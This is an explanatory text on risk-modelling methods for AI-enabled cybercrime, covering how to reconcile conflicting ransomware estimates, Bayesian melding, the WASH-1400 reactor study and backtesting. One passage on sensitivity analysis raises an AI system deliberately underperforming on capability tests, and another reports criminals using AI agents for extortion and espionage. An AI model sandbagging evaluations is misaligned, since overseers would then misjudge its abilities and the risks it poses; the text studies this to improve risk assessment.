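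The conviction data do concern individuals. *Two Foreign Nationals Plead Guilty to Participation in LockBit Ransomware Group*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, names two men, and SecurityWeek reports that each used LockBit against at least 12 victims. These counts are minimums, so each man may have carried out more than four to six attacks a year.

Two men are a very small sample, though, and each may have been a one-person affiliate. Someone who works alone does every job in an attack, while members of a larger group share the jobs, so a group of ten will not necessarily carry out ten times as many attacks as one person. Multiplying by ten also conflicts with the working-time estimate, in which only six of the ten members carry out attacks. Multiplying by six instead would give 210.

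The three-factor calculation contains the same error. It used 35 successes per group and put the scenario's yearly harm at $280 million. With 3.5 successes per group, the estimate falls to $28 million.

### Checking the chosen value against other records

A consistency check uses an estimate to calculate a quantity that the modeller can compare with records. At a 10% success rate, 200 attempts a year would produce 20 successes, but the records that Murray and colleagues collected show three to six per affiliate. The 6.4% success rate from their own model would produce about 13, which is still at least twice the recorded number.

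A police operation against LockBit provides a better record. The UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports, using data from the gang's own systems, that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024. The 148 affiliates, out of 194, who built at least one attack averaged about 28 a year each.

Building an attack presumably means preparing a copy of the ransomware. Affiliates may do that at different stages, so 28 builds a year may not mean 28 attempts. If they do it before trying to break in, the two numbers are the same. If they wait until they are ready to lock the victim's files, the count of builds leaves out every attempt that failed earlier. In the SaferAI model only 8% of attempts get that far, so 28 builds would mean 350 attempts.

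The number of negotiations is easier to interpret. At least 2,110 victims negotiated, or about eight a year for each affiliate who built attacks. A victim who negotiates has almost certainly suffered a successful attack, and other victims presumably refused to negotiate, so eight is probably an underestimate of successful attacks. It is still more than twice the three a year that Murray and colleagues calculated for LockBit. They divided the gang's victims by 190 affiliates and four years, although many affiliates were probably active for only part of that time.

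The average affiliate may also be smaller than the group in the scenario. Murray and colleagues assume that the 700 affiliates consist of 200 ten-person groups and 500 groups of one or two people, which makes about 3,000 people in all, or 4.3 per affiliate. If successes rise in proportion to membership, a ten-person group has about 2.3 times as many as the average affiliate. The table shows the number of attempts per group under each combination, with a 10% success rate.

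| Successes per affiliate per year | Group size makes no difference | Successes rise in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, from past victims | 35 | 82 |
| 8, from LockBit negotiations | 80 | 187 |

Only the most generous combination comes close to 200, so 200 is high but not absurd, and no combination comes close to 350. About 80 is a reasonable top-down estimate, though individual groups can be far more active. The National Crime Agency describes one affiliate that built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims in roughly 14 months.

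The police data also cast doubt on the figure of 400. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates seem never to have received a ransom. Some may have quit because they weren't paid, but an affiliate's need for money is still poor evidence of how often it attacks.

Even the amount a group needs to cover its costs is unclear. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month, though they question how well it fits this scenario. Affiliates also give about 20% of each ransom to the gang that supplies the software. At the average ransom of $550,000 used in the model's calculation of harm, a group would cover its costs with fewer than three payments a year, which would take about 91 attempts. At the typical ransom of about $100,000 given in the scenario description, it would need 15 payments and 500 attempts. The modeller should settle which ransom applies before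 using this method.

### Weighting estimates by their precision

Once two estimates measure the same thing, a modeller can combine them by giving more weight to the more precise one, usually by weighting each estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. For quantities that could be several times too high or too low, this method works better on their logarithms, because an error of a factor of two then counts the same in either direction.

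The original figures of 150 and 350 show the arithmetic. Suppose the 150 is good to within a factor of 3, meaning a 90% chance that the true value lies between 50 and 450. This matches what Murray and colleagues say about estimates of capacity. Suppose the 350 is good to within a factor of 5. Murray and colleagues give no such figure, so the 5 is an assumption for this example. The calculation then goes as follows:

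1. Find each weight, using 1 ÷ (ln k)² for an estimate that is good to within a factor of k. The weights are 0.83 for the 150 and 0.39 for the 350.
2. Divide each by their sum, which gives 68% and 32%.
3. Average the logarithms with these weights and convert back: 150^0.68 × 350^0.32 ≈ 196.
4. Find the logarithm of the new uncertainty factor, which is 1 ÷ √(0.83 + 0.39) = 0.91. The factor itself is about 2.5.

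The combined estimate is therefore 196, with a 90% range of about 79 to 486. Murray and colleagues reached nearly the same result by judgement, estimating 200 with a range of 75 to 500. The match shows that their judgement was a sensible compromise between the two figures, but it doesn't show whether those figures were right.

The assumed factor of 5 has little effect on the central value. A factor of 3 gives 229, and a factor of 10 gives about 175. Correcting the unit error has a much larger effect. With 35 in place of 350 and the same uncertainties, the combined estimate falls to 94. Using the police data's figure of 80 gives about 123, with a range of 50 to 300.

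When a units error makes one figure ten times too large, no opposite error cancels it. Averaging reduces the error, but the result here is still about twice what it should be.

A modeller can't rely on a large disagreement to reveal such mistakes either. If one estimate is good to within a factor of 3 and the other to within a factor of 5, and their errors are independent, they will differ by more than a factor of 7 about one time in ten. The figures of 150 and 350 look compatible because they differ by a factor of only 2.3, but the corrected figures, 150 and 35, differ by a factor of 4.3.

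### When estimates share inputs

The range of 79 to 486 is also too narrow, because the calculation treats the two errors as independent. Both estimates depend on the group having ten members. If it has only five, and three of them work on attacks, the working-time estimate falls to 75 and the estimate from past successes falls to 175. The combined estimate also falls by half, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that both estimates share.

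If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weights give a range of about 65 to 590. The combined estimate is then accurate only to within a factor of 3, which is no better than the working-time estimate alone.

Adding the figure of 400 makes the problem worse. It relies on the same 10% success rate as the 350, so if the true rate is 5%, both figures double. A modeller who treats the 400 as a third independent estimate, also accurate to within a factor of 5, gets a combined estimate of 233 with a narrower range of 106 to 514, despite having learned nothing new about ransomware groups.

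Other ways of combining distributions make weaker assumptions about independence. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) compares several methods, including multiplying the distributions and taking a weighted average of either their logarithms (log pooling) or the distributions themselves (linear pooling). When both distributions are lognormal, multiplying them is the same as weighting by precision. The table shows the result of each method for the figures of 150 and 350, with equal pooling weights.

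| Method | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the distributions | 196 | 79–486 |
| Log pooling | 196 | 54–708 |
| Linear pooling | 211 | 56–1,230 |
| Use the working-time estimate alone | 150 | 50–450 |

Suppose two experts give identical ranges because they have read the same report. Multiplying their distributions produces a narrower range because it treats them as separate evidence, while log and linear pooling return the range they both gave. Log pooling is safer than multiplying when a modeller suspects shared inputs but cannot measure them. Linear pooling suits cases where one estimate may be wrong and nobody knows which, because it keeps the extreme values of both.

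The choice of method matters most when the distributions disagree. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* calls multiplication the least intuitive of these methods because its result is so concentrated, and advises against melding when the conflict is substantial.

### Bayesian melding

The methods so far combine two estimates of the same factor, but often a modeller instead has separate beliefs about a model's inputs and its output. In the ransomware model, attempts per group and the probability of success are inputs, and successes per group are an output. If the modeller expects 150 attempts, a 10% success rate and only six successes, these beliefs conflict, because the inputs imply 15 successes.

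Bayesian melding revises all of these beliefs together. Researchers first developed it to estimate how fast whale populations were growing, and Poole and Raftery published the version in general use in 2000. As *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015) explains, the modeller has two distributions for the output: one calculated from the inputs, and one stated directly. Log pooling combines them:

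pooled distribution ∝ (calculated from inputs)^α × (stated directly)^(1 − α)

The symbol ∝ means that the modeller rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the inputs more influence. The modeller then adjusts the inputs to agree with the pooled output.

Suppose the 150 attempts are accurate to within a factor of 3, and the 10% success rate and the six successes are each accurate to within a factor of 2. With α = 0.5, the pooled estimate is about 7.4 successes a year. Matching it lowers the estimate of attempts from 150 to 90 and the success rate from 10% to 8.2%. The estimate of attempts changes more because it was less certain.

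Melding is no better than averaging at detecting a unit error. If the modeller mistakenly believed that each group had 35 successes a year, the same calculation would raise attempts to 240 and the success rate to 12%, so the mistake would affect a factor that was correct.

Most models are too complicated for such a direct calculation, so modellers use simulation. Alkema, Raftery and Clark (2007), in *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding*, applied the method to a model that the United Nations used to estimate the share of people with HIV. The model has four inputs: the rate of infection, the share of people initially at risk, the year the epidemic began, and how people change their behaviour in response. The procedure has four steps:

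1. Draw many sets of inputs from wide ranges.
2. Run the model on each set to get a history of the epidemic.
3. Give each history a weight according to how well it fits test results from pregnant women at clinics, and a weight of zero if it breaks a limit set by experts, such as a prevalence below 10% in 1980.
4. Draw again from the sets of inputs, choosing those with higher weights more often.

For Uganda, where prevalence had peaked at around 28% in 1990, the 95% range for 2010 was 2% to 7%. Each input was very uncertain on its own, but only some combinations of inputs could reproduce the recorded epidemic.

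A ransomware modeller could use the same procedure with a simple limit, for instance by rejecting any draw in which an average group has more than 40 successes a year. The modeller then needs only a value that they are confident the output cannot exceed, rather than a full distribution for it. Using the same record twice would make the result look more certain than it is, for example if the LockBit negotiations helped to set the number of attempts and were then used again to weight the draws.

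### Calibrating a detailed model with an overall estimate

The same idea applies to a whole risk model. Suppose the four-factor ransomware model gives $102 million a year, while a panel of experts who have not seen it estimate the total at $41 million, lower by a factor of 2.5. If the modellers trust the panel completely, they have to adjust the factors until their product is $41 million. The least certain factors should change most, in proportion to the square of the logarithm of their uncertainty. The uncertainties in this table are assumptions.

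| Factor | Original value | Good to within a factor of | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 2.5 | 160 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 2 | 5.6% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | 1.5 | $0.77 million |

More than half of the correction goes to the number of groups. If the panel's estimate is also uncertain, the modeller should make only part of the correction, as in melding.

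These adjustments are a stopgap because they make the total agree with the panel's estimate without explaining the disagreement, and the true cause may be something the model leaves out. Comparing the estimates both with and without AI helps. If the detailed model gives 2.5 times the panel's figure in both cases, the baseline values are probably too high, and the model's estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk can still be right. If the two estimates agree without AI but not with it, the problem lies in how the model represents the effects of AI. For example, the model may leave out firms' improvements to their defences.

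In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest a similar check against recorded harm. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline but the yearly figures show no visible effect, the modeller should review the model. A discrepancy that large is hard to miss even in poor data, but differences between sources could easily hide a smaller one.

### Keeping several models

Sometimes it is better to keep the estimates separate. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field will need several risk models instead of one. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator asking whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit may want a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between defences may only need to know which works best. The other reason is that modellers can compare models built on different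 assumptions. If the models agree, the result is more credible, and if they disagree, the modeller can see which assumption matters.

The working-time and income estimates are two small models of what limits a ransomware group. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. If working time is the limit, the group still makes 150 attempts, and its successes double from 15 to 30. If the group instead stops once it has 12 ransoms, it needs 200 attempts rather than 400, and its successes stay at 40. Averaging the two estimates would hide the most useful finding, that the harm AI adds depends on whether criminals use the time they save to attack more firms.

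The models also differ on the effect of making firms harder to break into. This reduces successful attacks if working time is the limit, but a group that insists on 12 ransoms will respond by attacking more firms, as long as it has the time. Halving the cost of recovery reduces the harm by the same proportion in both models. A government could therefore support better backups with some confidence, but would need to know more about criminals' behaviour to predict the benefit of stronger network defences. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on which measures work best can matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

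When a decision requires a single number, one option is Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted better in the past. Weather forecasters have used it to produce narrower and better calibrated ranges than their unadjusted sets of forecasts. But they can score their models every day, while AI risk models have hardly any outcomes to compare with their predictions, so for now the weights would mostly depend on judgement.

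### A checklist for two estimates that disagree

The order of these checks matters, because weighting comes last and cannot correct a mistake that the earlier steps missed.

1. **Units.** Write the unit beside every number and see whether the units cancel. Successes per affiliate divided by successes per attempt gives attempts per affiliate. Multiplying that by people per affiliate gives a unit with no useful meaning, which would have exposed the error in the 350.
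2. **Definitions.** Check that both estimates cover the same events. The scenario includes only break-ins through software flaws at mid-sized firms, whereas LockBit's victims were of all sizes and its affiliates got in by several routes. Even a correct count of successes per affiliate may therefore be too high for this scenario.
3. **Shared inputs.** List the inputs to each estimate, then change them one at a time. Any input that moves both estimates makes their agreement less informative.
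4. **Omitted routes.** Look for ways of reaching the same result that one estimate leaves out. A group that buys access to a network from another criminal, or uses one flaw against many firms at once, may need far less than five days per attempt. The working-time estimate would then be too low.
5. **Weighting.** Combine the estimates only if they still measure the same quantity. Choose a method that allows for the inputs they share, and publish the separate estimates beside the combined one so that readers can see how far apart they were.

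## Testing a component model against what happened

Two estimates can agree and both be wrong, so a modeller also needs to compare a model's estimates with what happened. Nuclear power has the longest history of such comparisons. Since the 1960s, engineers have calculated accident rates from the failures of pumps, valves and operators, and the worst accidents since then are well documented.

### Reactor estimates before 1975

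*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates that the US Atomic Energy Commission obtained in the mid-1960s of the chance of a major accident per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). One, based on a short operating record, was no more than 1 in 500. The other, based on judgement and component failure data, was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion.

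The two sets of figures did not strictly conflict, because the first gave only an upper limit. A short record cannot show that an accident is very rare, even if none has happened. The regulatory staff considered the second set useless.

A later dispute shows how a component calculation can produce such tiny numbers. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One reason for the higher estimates was that a common cause could disable several backups at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor in this way.

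Suppose a reactor has three relays, any one of which can shut it down, and each fails one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. If a shared defect also disables all three one time in 100,000, the chance that all three fail is about 10,000 times higher.

### How WASH-1400 calculated the chance of a core melt

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the Reactor Safety Study, also known by its report number, WASH-1400. Some 60 people worked on it over three years. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final version in October 1975. It covered the two kinds of water-cooled reactor in use in the United States, and its central calculation had four steps:

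1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power.
2. Draw an event tree for each one, showing which safety systems have to work afterwards.
3. Draw a fault tree for each system, down to parts such as relays and gaskets, and calculate its chance of failing.
4. Multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in a melted core, then add up the paths.

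For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence of failures melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The method can estimate how likely a system is to fail even if no one has seen it fail, provided there are records for its parts. A typical fault tree in the study had about 300 basic causes that could combine in about 30,000 ways to disable the system.

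Rasmussen's team also counted human error and maintenance, which earlier fault trees had often left out. In their figures, a valve has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being closed because of a fault, but an operator working without supervision may have a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open it. If maintenance also takes the valve out of service for one hour a week, that adds another 0.6%. Together, the three causes give about a 1.6% chance that the valve is unavailable, some 160 times the chance from faults alone.

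The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year.

According to Wellock, this surprised officials, who had expected about one in a million. Rasmussen had given them a rough figure of that size in 1973, before his team had done much work on fault trees. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because the 1973 figure was for a core melt with serious health effects. But the detailed work also changed the team's view of the causes. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks.

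### Why the regulator partly withdrew its support

Critics attacked the study as soon as it appeared. After a senior congressman expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed outside specialists to review it. The NRC accepted their findings in a January 1979 policy statement, which Lewis (1979), an NRC staff lawyer, sent to the appeal board in a licensing case.

The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the ranges around them were much too narrow. They blamed inadequate data, questionable statistics and the team's inability to quantify common causes. They also found that the team had ignored or evaded some valid criticism of the draft.

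They criticized the executive summary most harshly, because they considered it a poor description of the report. The summary compared reactor accidents with risks such as air crashes. Wellock notes that those risks were well measured, while Rasmussen's probabilities were highly uncertain. A reader could easily have thought both sets of figures equally reliable.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, but it did not reject the method. The reviewers had called fault and event trees the best tool available where the data were adequate, and the NRC told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that met this condition.

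### What Three Mile Island showed about the list of causes

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a relief valve had opened as it should and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

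The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators thought the system held too much water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The investigators concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had made a similar mistake in 1977, when their reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Engineers had warned about the problem, but nobody passed the warnings on to other plants.

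WASH-1400 had included this kind of accident, and found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could be just as damaging. The investigators criticised the NRC for making no systematic use of the study when it reviewed reactor designs. The study's list of causes was more useful than its total, because the NRC could have acted on the ranking of small leaks above large ones without trusting the figure of 1 in 20,000.

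A component model can include a cause and still give it the wrong probability. Human error is especially hard to estimate. Analysts can more easily estimate how often an operator forgets a valve than how often a crew turns down a working safety system because its training was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that reactor risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

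The investigators also claimed that, on WASH-1400's figures, such an accident "should have been expected" by 1979, because American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years. That is not true of a core melt, because at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number in 400 reactor-years is only 0.02. The claim would require a rate of about 1 in 400, 50 times higher. The investigators may have been thinking of the leak alone, since most leaks do not end in a melted core.

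### Calculated rates and the accident record

In 1975 the operating record was too short to test the estimate well. The Reactor Safety Study noted that reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. But if the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would have been a 13% chance of no fuel melting in that time.

The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three cores melted at Fukushima, making five in total.

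A rate of 1 in 10,000 predicts 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 accidents. To find out whether three is surprisingly many, a modeller can use the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of exactly k independent events when the expected number is λ:

probability of k events = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 2, the chances of zero, one and two accidents add up to 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of three or more. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

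| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 1 in 310,000 |

The record rules out rates of one in a million and 1 in 1,000. It fits 1 in 10,000 better than 1 in 20,000, but not by enough to settle which is right. The top-down estimate of the average rate is 3 ÷ 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, with a 90% range from roughly 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,600. Even after half a century of operation, the ends of that range differ by a factor of about nine.

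The calculated rates look worse if the modeller counts melted cores. WASH-1400's rate is per reactor, so it predicts one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, and there have been five. This count is suitable for comparing averages but not for the Poisson formula, which assumes independent events, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. Multiplying the rate for one reactor by the number of reactors does not show that several might fail on the same day.

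### Old accidents and new reactors

A plant's owner could reply that this record is weak evidence about one modern reactor. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that WASH-1400 did not cover, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each accident. WASH-1400 similarly warned in 1975 against applying its rate to the reactors of the year 2000, because later designs were expected to be safer, as had happened with cars and aircraft.

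The reply is reasonable, but narrowing the record leaves less data. American reactors, nearly all of them water-cooled, are a closer match to those WASH-1400 covered, and they have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would be about one in five, so the American record gives little reason to reject the estimate.

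The same calculation in 1979 would have given a chance of only 2%, and the rate would have looked badly wrong. A test is biased against the model if it ends just after a disaster, and in the model's favour if it ends after a long quiet period. The modeller should therefore choose the end date before knowing what will happen.

A plant-specific calculation can include a higher sea wall or a new backup pump, which a worldwide average cannot, so the component model is the better guide to which improvement to make at a particular plant. The accident record is a necessary check on estimates of how many accidents a whole fleet will have. If the calculated rates for all the plants add up to far fewer accidents than have happened, the modeller has to explain the difference, and cannot do so by claiming that every plant is safer than average.

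Even the number of accidents can take years to establish. In 1979 the investigators could not tell whether any fuel at Three Mile Island had melted, and one estimate ranged from none to a few tons. Workers later examined the core and found that about half of it had melted.

### A backtest for a cybercrime model

Insurers can check a model of flood damage against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues write that AI risk modelling lacks this kind of validation. For the worst risks the problem is partly built in, since the purpose of the models is to help prevent the events that would test them. Cybercrime happens every day, however, so a modeller could test a model of it as follows:

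1. Before the year begins, publish a range for the number of successful attacks and for the losses, together with the assumptions behind them.
2. Choose the records for the comparison, and define attacks and losses in the same way as those records do.
3. Add up the scenarios, without counting any attack twice.
4. At the end of the year, check whether the recorded figures fall within the published ranges.

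Publishing the range before the results are known prevents the modeller from adjusting the model afterwards or choosing the source that makes it look most accurate. The range should also be narrow enough that it could turn out to be wrong. A prediction of between $10 million and $10 billion would almost certainly be correct, so nobody would learn anything from testing it.

Predicting the number of attacks separately from losses is useful because a single huge loss can make a good model look bad for a year, while attack counts are less erratic.

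Matching definitions is harder, because estimates of cybercrime losses vary widely between sources. Estimated yearly harm in the small-firm ransomware scenario is $102 million, about three times the $32.3 million in the FBI's table for all ransomware in 2025. The FBI's figure usually leaves out lost business, which is a large part of the harm in the scenario, so the gap does not show that the scenario's estimate is too high.

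The nine SaferAI scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime. If they added up to less than the recorded total, the model could still be right, because the attacks it leaves out could account for the difference. If they added up to more than a complete and correctly defined total, the estimate for at least one scenario would have to be too high. To catch underestimates as well, someone would have to sort a sample of recorded incidents by scenario. If 5% of them matched the small-firm scenario, the modeller could compare the model's prediction for that scenario with 5% of all recorded attacks.

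### When AI and defences change in the same year

Testing a prediction about AI is harder still. Suppose a modeller predicts that a new AI system will double the success rate of attacks, from 6% to 12%. The system arrives, but firms also improve their defences enough to halve the success rate, so it stays at 6%. The prediction looks wrong even though the estimated effect of AI was right.

Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that it is difficult to link a change in attacks to a particular level of AI ability, because AI systems keep improving. They advise recording the abilities of the best open and closed models at each date, because criminals can use the two in different ways.

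A modeller can reduce the difficulty by publishing the formula along with the prediction. At the end of the year, anyone can replace the assumed level of AI ability and the assumed defences with the actual ones and recalculate. If the new result matches the records, the formula was sound and only the inputs were wrong. If it does not, the formula itself may be wrong. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption with its supporting evidence, which would make this check much easier.

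Comparison with a world without AI will also get harder, because as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, nobody will be able to observe what the same attacks would have looked like without it. Incident records seldom help. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether an attack involved AI.

Large effects might still be visible. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI systems can solve nearly all of the BountyBench hacking test. Murray and colleagues think companies that track attackers would notice this. To confirm that attacks per group had risen, those companies would need to count groups as well as attacks, since more groups attacking at the same rate would also raise the total.

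Murray and colleagues also suggest looking for changes in the data of companies that face very large numbers of attacks, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies can see many failed attempts, which rarely appear in public records. Researchers could use their data to test the success rate of a single step, although these companies have much stronger defences than a firm with 100 employees.

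### Planted errors

Until a full backtest is possible, modellers can test parts of a model or the process that produced it. SaferAI tested the process by planting three errors, all of which the outside reviewer questioned.

Murray and colleagues counted an error as caught if the reviewer's comments implied an estimate closer to their original than to the false one. For execution, they had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%, so this error was caught. For privilege escalation, they had raised it from 70% to 90%, and the reviewer objected without suggesting a figure. A reviewer who believed the right figure was 85%, which is closer to the false estimate, could have made the same objection, so it is not clear that this error was caught.

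Three errors are too few to show how reliable the process is. A reviewer who catches only half of all such errors still has a one in eight chance of catching all three. The team's advance warning also gave this reviewer a reason to be suspicious. The published log includes comments only on the three false estimates. If the reviewer also objected to most of the nine genuine ones, the result would mean very little.

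A better test would use several reviewers, give some of them a model with no planted errors, and also count objections to the genuine estimates. Even then, it would measure only whether reviewers notice estimates that differ from what specialists generally believe. It could not reveal a mistaken belief that the team and the reviewers share.

### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. The table shows the results for the small-firm scenario when each input varies over its published range and the others stay at their most likely values.

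| Input | Range | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1–40 | $10–410 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 75–500 | $38–256 million |
| Execution | 20–90% | $41–184 million |
| Initial access | 25–90% | $43–154 million |
| Collection | 75–95% | $85–108 million |

Better data on the number of groups would reduce the uncertainty in the result far more than better data on how often attackers manage to collect files. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts provide the estimates. If they do, the modeller can be more confident about where to direct research.

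However, the analysis covers only the inputs and connections that the modeller has thought of. Rasmussen's team ran an elaborate version for common causes of failure, in which they took groups of parts that might share a weakness, assumed each group would fail as easily as a single part, and recalculated. The results barely changed, which the team took as a sign that their figures were stable. Three years later, the reviewers named common causes as one reason the study's ranges were too narrow.

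AI risk models may have their own common cause of error. Their estimates depend on tests of an AI system's capabilities, and a test can understate those capabilities if the testers do not try hard enough or if the system deliberately performs badly. Murray and colleagues expect that such an error would lower the estimates in every scenario and would matter more than any other input. Changing one probability at a time would not show this effect. The modeller would have to assume that the system is more capable than its test scores indicate and recalculate all the estimates.

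### Predictions registered before an uplift study

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, the difference between the groups is good evidence of what the AI contributed. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies in cybersecurity, and think this may be the least noisy way to compare their models with reality.

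Detecting small effects would require very large studies. SaferAI's most likely value for the chance of getting into a small firm's network is 60% without AI and 66% with the best AI of autumn 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group. With 50 in each, they could reliably detect only differences of around 25 percentage points or more. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore compatible with both a six-point increase and no increase.

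A successful prediction would support only the part of the model that the study tested. Volunteers on a practice network may get different results from criminals attacking a real company, whose staff may notice the attack and respond. The study also would not measure how many people take up ransomware because AI has made it easier, or how many more attacks each group attempts. Each result would apply only to the AI systems tested, so researchers would have to repeat the study as new ones appear.

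## Estimating factors that AI is changing

A risk model needs a value for every factor at the current level of AI capability. Uplift studies can supply only a few of these values, and modellers can no longer get most of the others from recorded totals.

### Why recorded totals lag behind AI

The latest yearly cybercrime totals, which the FBI and others published in 2026, cover 2025. The AI systems that SaferAI treated as the best available came out in autumn 2025, so criminals had them for only the last few months of that year. Totals for 2026 will come out in 2027 and then be revised. By then, attackers will have newer systems.

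Incident reports come out sooner. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that the AI developer Anthropic made public in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. In the second, which Anthropic reported that November, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

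These figures are an unreliable basis for estimating risk factors. Seventeen targets a month is about 200 a year, the number SaferAI estimated for a ten-person ransomware group without AI. But Anthropic presumably publicised the case because it was extreme, and nobody knows how many other criminals tried the same thing and gave up.

The 80–90% figure is a share of the work, and its effect on the number of attacks depends on what limits the attackers. They could carry out five to ten times as many attacks if their only limit is time for tactical work, but they might carry out no more than before if they are short of worthwhile targets.

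Anthropic could see what AI had done because the attackers were using its own system. Victims usually can't see this, and a developer that lets people download a model can't see what they do with it on their own computers. Jackson and colleagues point out that incident records rarely provide the missing information.

### The loss of the AI-free baseline

To measure uplift, a modeller needs a value for the factor without AI as well as with it. While only some attackers use AI, the recorded rate is a mixture:

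recorded success rate = (share using AI × their success rate) + (share not using AI × their success rate)

Suppose 6% of attempts succeeded before AI, and 9% succeed now. If 30% of attempts now involve AI, and the rest still succeed 6% of the time, then attempts with AI must succeed 16% of the time. If 60% involve AI, the figure is 11%. The same rise in the success rate is therefore consistent with very different effects of AI, and few records include the share of attempts that involve it.

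Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't can overstate AI's effect, because the most skilled groups may adopt it first and would have done better anyway. Once nearly all attackers use AI, no comparison group is left. The modeller can keep using the pre-AI baseline, but it will become less accurate as defences, ransom payments and the criminal market change for reasons unrelated to AI.

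SaferAI's baseline may already include some help from AI. Murray and colleagues define it as a world in which attackers' AI cannot solve even the easiest test task in their model. They support this by noting that GPT-4o, a leading system in May 2024, solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. But that is five tasks out of 40, probably including some of the easiest, and several of the baseline figures come from 2025. If experts added the effect of AI to these figures, they may have counted part of that effect twice.

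Some AI developers use a different baseline, comparing each new system with the AI and other tools already available. Under Amazon's safety framework, for example, the test is whether a system gives attackers material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that such comparisons can gradually make dangerous abilities seem normal. If five systems in a row each raise the risk by 20%, every increase may look tolerable, but together they bring the risk to about 2.5 times its original level.

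### From a test score to a risk factor

SaferAI's bottom-up answer is to estimate each factor as a function of what AI can do, so that the model can be updated when a new system appears without waiting for a year's losses. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a test of AI ability to serve as the key risk indicator for each factor.
2. Pick several of its tasks, from easy to hard.
3. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
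4. Find where a real AI system falls on that scale, and interpolate between the experts' answers.
5. Put the new values into the risk equation.

Murray and colleagues considered 24 tests, looking for ones that current AI could not complete, that other researchers trusted, and that had realistic tasks, fixed scoring and a clear order of difficulty. They chose Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Cybench has a natural measure of difficulty, the time that the fastest human team took. For BountyBench, they had a language model rank the tasks and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking.

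In the small-firm ransomware scenario, BountyBench results inform the estimates for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the early steps of an attack. Cybench results inform those for the later steps, the ransom and the recovery cost. Some of these factors are only weakly related to their benchmark. Murray and colleagues say that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark, and the human experts disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

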